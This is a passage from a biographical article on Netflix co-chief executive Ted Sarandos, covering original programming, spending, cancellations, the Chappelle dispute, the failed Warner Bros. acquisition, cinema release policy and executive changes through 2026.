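In 2013, *House of Cards* won three Emmys, including one for Fincher's directing. Sarandos recalled some confusion over whether a streaming series should qualify. The awards showed other film-makers that a series on Netflix could win the same recognition as one on HBO.

Netflix had about 33 million subscribers before the series and more than 125 million by 2018. Sarandos explained the growth to *Vulture* (2018) as a loop: "More shows, more watching; more watching, more subs", which led to more revenue and more programmes. Originals probably helped a great deal, but they did not cause all of the growth, because Netflix also opened in most of the world during those years.

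Spending rose too, although the published figures do not all describe the same thing.

| Year | Amount | Description of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6 billion | Reported budget for programmes, including licences |
| 2018 | About $12 billion | Cash spent on programmes, including licences |
| 2025 | $18 billion | Planned spending on "content" |
| 2026 | $20 billion | Planned spending on "film and TV production" |

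The last description comes from Sarandos, who told a Senate subcommittee in February 2026 that $20 billion was $8 billion more than Netflix had spent in 2018. That implies $12 billion for 2018, which matches the company's cash spending on all programmes, including licensed ones. "Production" therefore seems too narrow a word for the total, and spending on originals alone would be lower. On these figures, the budget doubled between 2016 and 2018 and grew by another two thirds by 2026.

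### Cancellations, secrecy and volume

Critics accuse Netflix of cancelling series before they can find an audience. A well-known example is *One Day at a Time*, a comedy about a Cuban-American family, which Netflix dropped in 2019 after three seasons. According to a press report that Boykis quotes in the newsletter Normcore Tech, Netflix compared a programme's cost with its viewing, counting new subscribers more heavily. By that measure, a later season can do badly even if existing fans still love it.

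New York magazine (2018) reported that Holland's team also looked at "completion", meaning how quickly subscribers finished a season. At the meeting the magazine described, the team decided that the zombie comedy *Santa Clarita Diet* had enough "gas in the tank" for a third season. Netflix cancelled the show the following year.

Sarandos has said that Netflix never cancelled a successful show, and that the cancelled ones cost too much for the size of their audience. This is a sound commercial reason, but it depends on Netflix's own definition of success. A series that people watch slowly, for example, does badly when judged by how many viewers finish it. His defence also fits poorly with his 2012 criticism of networks for judging new series over periods that were "way too small", and with his promise to give programmes longer to find their viewers.

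For years, outsiders could not check Sarandos's claims of success. In February 2013 he called *House of Cards* "the most-watched thing on Netflix right now" but gave no figures (The Verge, *House of Cards the 'most-watched' show on Netflix, will 'Arrested Development' follow?*). He said comparing it with network ratings would be "apples and oranges" and that he had no motivation to publish numbers.

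Sarandos had a point that Netflix's audiences were hard to compare with network ratings, which counted viewers around the time of a broadcast, whereas Netflix was content to gather them over a year or more. But keeping viewing figures secret also helped Netflix in negotiations, because producers could not easily prove that they had made a hit. In December 2023 Netflix began publishing the hours viewed for most of its catalogue, and Sarandos acknowledged that the lack of figures had created mistrust among producers.

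People who complain about the quantity of Netflix's original programming often start from Sarandos's own ambition. He told GQ in 2013 that the goal was "to become HBO faster than HBO can become us". Sarandos dates the remark to 2012, and in June of that year he made a similar point to the Carsey-Wolf Center, saying that Netflix had to make better originals before HBO could match its technology.

In 2024 Sarandos said his remark about HBO was the one quote he would take back. He told the New York Times that he should have named CBS and the BBC as well, because prestige programming was "a boutique business". Techdirt's *Netflix Co-CEO* (2024) took this as an admission that Netflix had given up on quality to satisfy investors, and pointed to its "bottomless roster of terrible reality TV shows".

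Techdirt reads too much into the retreat. In the same 2012 interview, Sarandos argued that Netflix needed a broad catalogue because tastes differ so much, even within a household. HBO was always a poor model for such a service, though mentioning it was useful when trying to persuade Fincher's peers that Netflix was serious. In 2026, when Netflix was trying to buy HBO along with Warner Bros., Sarandos described HBO to senators as an "add-on" to an "anchor" service like Netflix.

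## Co-chief executive since 2020, industry posts and honours

### The promotion of July 2020

On 16 July 2020 Netflix made Sarandos co-chief executive alongside Reed Hastings and gave him a seat on the board. He remained in charge of content, which C21Media's *Sarandos named Netflix co-CEO* describes as acquiring, creating and marketing everything on the service. Netflix had already set the same total pay for both men that year, though Sarandos took much more of his as salary and Hastings took nearly all of his in stock options.

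Hastings told shareholders to think of the promotion as "formalising how we already run the business today". Jenkins (2020), in *Ted Sarandos was already co-CEO of Netflix*, agreed, noting that Sarandos appeared in public so much more often than Hastings that casual observers might have thought he was already the chief executive.

Netflix's shares fell 9.5% in after-hours trading that day. The appointment, which left two men doing the same jobs under new titles, probably had little to do with the fall. Netflix had announced it with its quarterly results. TechCentral reported that the company forecast 2.5 million new subscribers for the next three months, when analysts expected 5.3 million, and that its earnings per share were also lower than analysts had expected. An analyst quoted in the report blamed the company's weak forecast.

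Hastings also said that day, "To be totally clear, I'm in for a decade," and he stayed on as co-chief executive for two and a half years.

### The dispute over *The Closer*

In October 2021 Netflix released *The Closer*, a stand-up special in which the comedian Dave Chappelle joked at length about transgender people. Some employees objected, and Sarandos defended the special in two internal memos. He cited Chappelle's popularity and the company's commitment to creative freedom, and wrote that "content on screen doesn't directly translate to real-world harm".

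The last claim made the dispute worse. Netflix had released *Disclosure*, a documentary about how films and television shaped attitudes to transgender people, and Sarandos had spent years telling film-makers that their stories mattered. The comedian Hannah Gadsby, whom he had cited as evidence of Netflix's variety, publicly objected to being used in Chappelle's defence.

Employees walked out on 20 October and rallied outside a Netflix office in Los Angeles. They asked for more money for transgender and non-binary talent and for warnings on programmes like *The Closer*, but did not demand that Netflix remove the special. Netflix had dismissed an employee it accused of leaking internal figures to Bloomberg, but the employee denied being the source. According to the figures, Netflix had paid $24.1 million for *The Closer*, more than the $21.4 million it spent on all nine episodes of *Squid Game*.

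The day before the walkout, Sarandos told Variety that he had "screwed up" the internal communication and should have shown more humanity. He also conceded that stories affect the real world, but he still thought Netflix was right to release the special and keep it available. In May 2022 Netflix added a passage to its culture guidelines warning staff that they might have to work on titles they considered harmful.

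### Greg Peters replaces Hastings

In January 2023 Hastings became executive chairman, and Greg Peters, the chief operating officer, replaced him as co-chief executive. Hastings called the previous two and a half years "a baptism by fire" for Sarandos and Peters. That period included the pandemic and a fall in subscribers in the first half of 2022.

In his announcement, published by Netflix, he credited Sarandos with the move into original programming and its expansion into films, animation, unscripted shows and series from other countries. He credited Peters with partnerships, advertising, personalisation and the reorganisation of how the company hires and manages staff. Peters was also building the games business. The two have broadly kept to those areas, with Sarandos handling programming and relations with Hollywood, and Peters handling the product and how it makes money.

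Sarandos gave up some direct control in the same reshuffle, when Bela Bajaria became chief content officer and Scott Stuber became chairman of Netflix's film division. Both had already run large parts of the programming.

### The Warner Bros. agreement

In December 2025 Netflix agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery's film and television studios, HBO, and the streaming service HBO Max. In *Reed Hastings's exit from $455 billion Netflix 'had nothing to do with'*, Gerut (2026) values the deal at $82.7 billion including debt, about four times what Netflix planned to spend on programmes in 2026. She dates the proposal to January, but in February CNBC (2026) described the deal as closed in December, meaning that the companies had signed it.

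Netflix did not want Warner's cable channels, so Warner would first move them into a new company, Discovery Global, owned by Warner's shareholders. Netflix would then pay those shareholders $27.75 a share for the rest of Warner.

Sarandos defended the deal before a Senate antitrust subcommittee on 3 February 2026. Sarandos argued that Netflix was buying things it lacked, including a business that made series for other networks and a film distributor that had earned more than $4 billion at the box office the year before. He also argued that the combined company would still be modest in size:

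| Share of American viewing time | Netflix | Netflix with Warner | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| All television | about 9% | about 10% | nearly 13% |
| Streaming services only | about 19% | roughly 20% | not given |

About 80% of HBO Max's American subscribers also had Netflix. Sarandos took this as evidence that customers saw the two services as different products, and he promised a discount to people who subscribed to both.

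These figures measure viewing hours, so they are a poor guide to how the merger would affect prices. YouTube accounts for a lot of viewing time, but most people watch it free, and few could use it to replace an HBO drama. When CNBC's interviewer made a similar point, Sarandos replied that YouTube appears beside Netflix on the television's home screen and also sells subscriptions. His answer is good on competition for viewing time but weaker on subscription prices.

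The 80% overlap doesn't rule out harm from a merger either. A household that pays for both services can cancel one if its price rises. After a merger, a household that dropped Netflix and kept HBO Max would still be paying Netflix, so the threat of cancellation would do less to restrain prices. Producers could lose too, since HBO had bid against Netflix for *House of Cards*, and a single owner would have little reason to bid against itself.

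Other objections concerned jobs in Hollywood and the future of cinemas. TheWrap's *Ted Sarandos Blames Netflix Stock Decline on WBD Bidding War* reported that Netflix was talking to unions, cinema owners, state attorneys general, the US Department of Justice and the European Commission.

### Paramount's rival offer

Paramount Skydance, a rival studio group run by David Ellison, made a $108 billion counteroffer within days of the Netflix agreement. The offer covered all of Warner Bros. Discovery, including its cable channels, so its total is not directly comparable with Netflix's. Paramount had offered $30 a share and, by mid-February, was suggesting $31. Netflix's $27.75 a share was better than $31 only if a Warner shareholder's stake in Discovery Global was worth more than $3.25 a share. Netflix's price could also change with how much debt the new company took on, though Sarandos thought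 an adjustment unlikely.

Warner's board preferred Netflix's offer, but on 17 February Netflix gave Warner seven days to negotiate with Paramount, which the agreement would otherwise have forbidden. Sarandos told CNBC that Paramount had been confusing shareholders with hypothetical offers and now had a week to "put their money where their mouth is".

In the same interview he argued that Paramount would combine two of Hollywood's five major studios and that its debts would force it to make deep cuts. Paramount had announced $6 billion in cuts, but he calculated that it would need $16 billion. He recalled that Disney and Fox had together released 33 films a year before they merged and about 20 afterwards. His concern about lost output was reasonable, but it worked best as an argument against Paramount. When asked how long he would keep Warner's studio separate, he talked about Paramount's debt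 and never gave a number of years.

The week of talks produced a better offer from Paramount. Netflix had the right to match it but withdrew in late February, and Paramount paid Netflix a $2.8 billion termination fee.

Sarandos told analysts in April that the cost had grown beyond the deal's net value to Netflix and that the company had been willing to "put emotion and ego aside and walk away", according to Gerut. He called the purchase "a nice to have, not a need to have". This seems to conflict with his statement in February that it would "future proof" the business for decades. But he had also said repeatedly during the bidding that Netflix was a disciplined buyer, and it did stop when the price rose.

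Sarandos offered the first-quarter results as evidence that Netflix had not lost focus. Revenue had grown by 16.2%, which supports his claim. Profit is weaker evidence, because it rose by $2.4 billion from a year earlier, less than the termination fee.

### From two cinema trips a year to a 45-day window

The bid also changed what Sarandos said about cinemas. In April 2025 Semafor reported that he had argued against cinema release, asking, "What is the consumer trying to tell you?" He said that box-office takings had not recovered from the pandemic and that the average American went to the cinema twice a year, while a typical Netflix subscriber watched seven films a month on the service.

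The comparison shows where people watch films, but it is little guide to what a cinema release can earn. Cinema-goers pay for each film, whereas Netflix earns nothing extra when a subscriber watches another one. A cinema release may also bring publicity that helps the film later on a streaming service.

Ten months later he promised the Senate that Warner's films would have 45-day windows in cinemas. TheWrap's *Ted Sarandos Promises Netflix Will Include Premium On-Demand in Warner Theatrical Window* reported that he also committed to then offering them for sale or rental at home before they reached HBO Max. "We're buying a business model and we're going to invest in it," he said. The promise made commercial sense, because Netflix would have been paying for Warner's box-office income and had no reason to destroy it. It was also what senators and cinema owners wanted to hear, though the owners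 doubted it would last.

Since the bid failed, Netflix has had no obligation to keep it. Sarandos still calls Netflix "a streaming-first business" (Taylor, 2026, *Netflix's Theatrical Strategy 'Has Evolved,' Ted Sarandos Says*). The company expected to put about 30 films in cinemas in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, but most played in a few places for a couple of weeks to qualify for awards.

Two releases planned for 2027 go further. Inquisitr's *Ted Sarandos says Netflix 'can't just write the biggest check' for talent* (2026), a digest of trade-press reports, quotes him as saying Greta Gerwig's *Narnia: The Magician's Nephew* will have a 45-day window. The animated film *Charlie Vs. the Chocolate Factory* will also get a traditional cinema release. He said Netflix had no data on how its films perform on the service after such a window, and that the results for *Narnia* would inform its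 strategy. He was more open on the subject than in 2025, and Netflix had no merger awaiting approval at the time.

### Generative AI in film production

Sarandos gave his latest view of generative AI at an investor conference on 7 December 2026, where he defended its use in David Fincher's *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, a Netflix film starring Brad Pitt. In *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher's 'Cliff Booth' Possible*, Bryant (2026) reports him saying that the technology had reduced menial technical work while the creative work remained human. He accepted that AI makes production faster and cheaper but said "there's a way bigger business in better movies". In February he had told CNBC that AI mainly saved time, especially in visual effects, and that a flood of "AI slop" would drive viewers towards quality. Netflix has a financial interest in this view because it paid $587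 million in the spring for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's company, which makes AI tools for film-makers. His distinction between menial and creative work is also less reassuring for people who do the technical work for a living.

### Departures, new hires and the share price

Hastings announced in April 2026 that he would leave the board. An analyst asked whether the Warner bid was the reason, since Hastings had opposed large acquisitions. Sarandos said there was no "palace intrigue" and that Hastings had championed the deal.

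Hastings left at the annual meeting on 4 June, ending a working partnership of more than 26 years with Sarandos. Jay Hoag, an investor who had sat on the board since 1999, became chairman (Reuters, *Netflix names longtime director Jay Hoag as chairman, succeeding Reed Hastings*, 2026). *Netflix's Jay Hoag Takes Over as Board Chairman* (Manfredi, 2026) reported that a majority of shareholders had voted against Hoag the year before, but that Netflix had declined his resignation.

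In October Sarandos replaced the content chief, Bajaria, with Peter Rice, who had run film and television businesses at Fox and television at Disney. Netflix announced that Bajaria was leaving after nearly ten years and thanked her for expanding its unscripted, live and sports programming. The trade site Deadline reported that Sarandos had fired her. The film chief, Dan Lin, left several days later. Netflix also laid off about 1,000 people that month, 6% of its workforce.

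Sarandos told analysts that Rice "understands talent relations" and that creative people could choose where to work, according to Fuster (2026) in *Ted Sarandos Explains Why He Chose Peter Rice*. Following the same reasoning, Netflix recruited Pamela Abdy and Michael De Luca, the former heads of film at Warner Bros., on 30 November to start a production label, The A.V. Club reported in *Netflix scoops up ex-Warner Bros. execs Pam Abdy and Mike De Luca*. They had overseen *Sinners*, *Weapons* and *One Battle After Another*. Sarandos had cited the three films' Oscar nominations to the Senate as a reason for buying the studio, which he failed to do.

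These changes came during a bad year for the shares. In February, with the price around $76, Sarandos blamed the fall mainly on uncertainty about the bidding war, along with worries about the industry and AI. He seems to have been partly right, since by mid-April, after the withdrawal, Netflix was worth $455 billion, or somewhat over $100 a share.

The later decline needs another explanation, most obviously slower growth. Cheng and Manfredi (2026), in *Netflix Explains How It Will Fix Its Growth Problem*, reported that third-quarter revenue rose 11.8%, the slowest rate since 2023. On 7 December the shares closed at $58, against a 52-week high of $109. That closing price was only about a fifth above the price on the evening of his promotion in 2020, adjusted for a ten-for-one share split in 2025.

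Total viewing grew by 2% in the first half of 2026, while revenue grew by 13%. Sarandos told investors that this showed "you can grow revenue and profits without growing engagement", though he added that Netflix wanted people to watch more. In 2018 he had said that more viewing brought in new subscribers, and therefore revenue. Higher prices and advertising can make up for slow growth in viewing for a while, but subscribers who watch no more than before may not keep accepting price rises.

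### Posts and honours

The American Film Institute elected Sarandos chair of its board by acclamation on 22 October 2026. The institute trains film-makers at its conservatory in Los Angeles, keeps a historical catalogue of American films and gives an annual lifetime achievement award. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Ted Sarandos Elected Chair of AFI Board of Directors* that Sarandos succeeded Bob Daly, a former head of Warner Bros., who had held the post for 17 years.

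Sarandos also chaired the trustees of the Academy Museum of Motion Pictures when it opened in Los Angeles in 2021. The museum belongs to the academy that awards the Oscars. His main outside business post has been on the board of the music streaming company Spotify. He joined the board in 2016 and was still a member in 2025.

Biographies also list him on the boards of the Peabody Awards, the Paley Center for Media and the American Cinematheque. They rarely say when such appointments end, so some may have lapsed. The Peabody Awards honour storytelling in broadcasting and digital media. The Paley Center keeps a television and radio archive and holds public interviews, including Sarandos's 2025 interview with Semafor. The American Cinematheque shows classic and independent films in Los Angeles. Netflix bought the Egyptian Theatre from it in 2020 and uses the cinema for premieres, so his Cinematheque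 post overlaps with Netflix's business.

*Time* magazine put Sarandos on its list of the world's 100 most influential people in 2013, the year *House of Cards* was released. In 2020 the Producers Guild of America gave him its Milestone Award for contributions to the entertainment industry. Britain made him a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in 2024, an honorary award because he is not a British citizen. By then Netflix was investing heavily in British productions such as *The Crown*.
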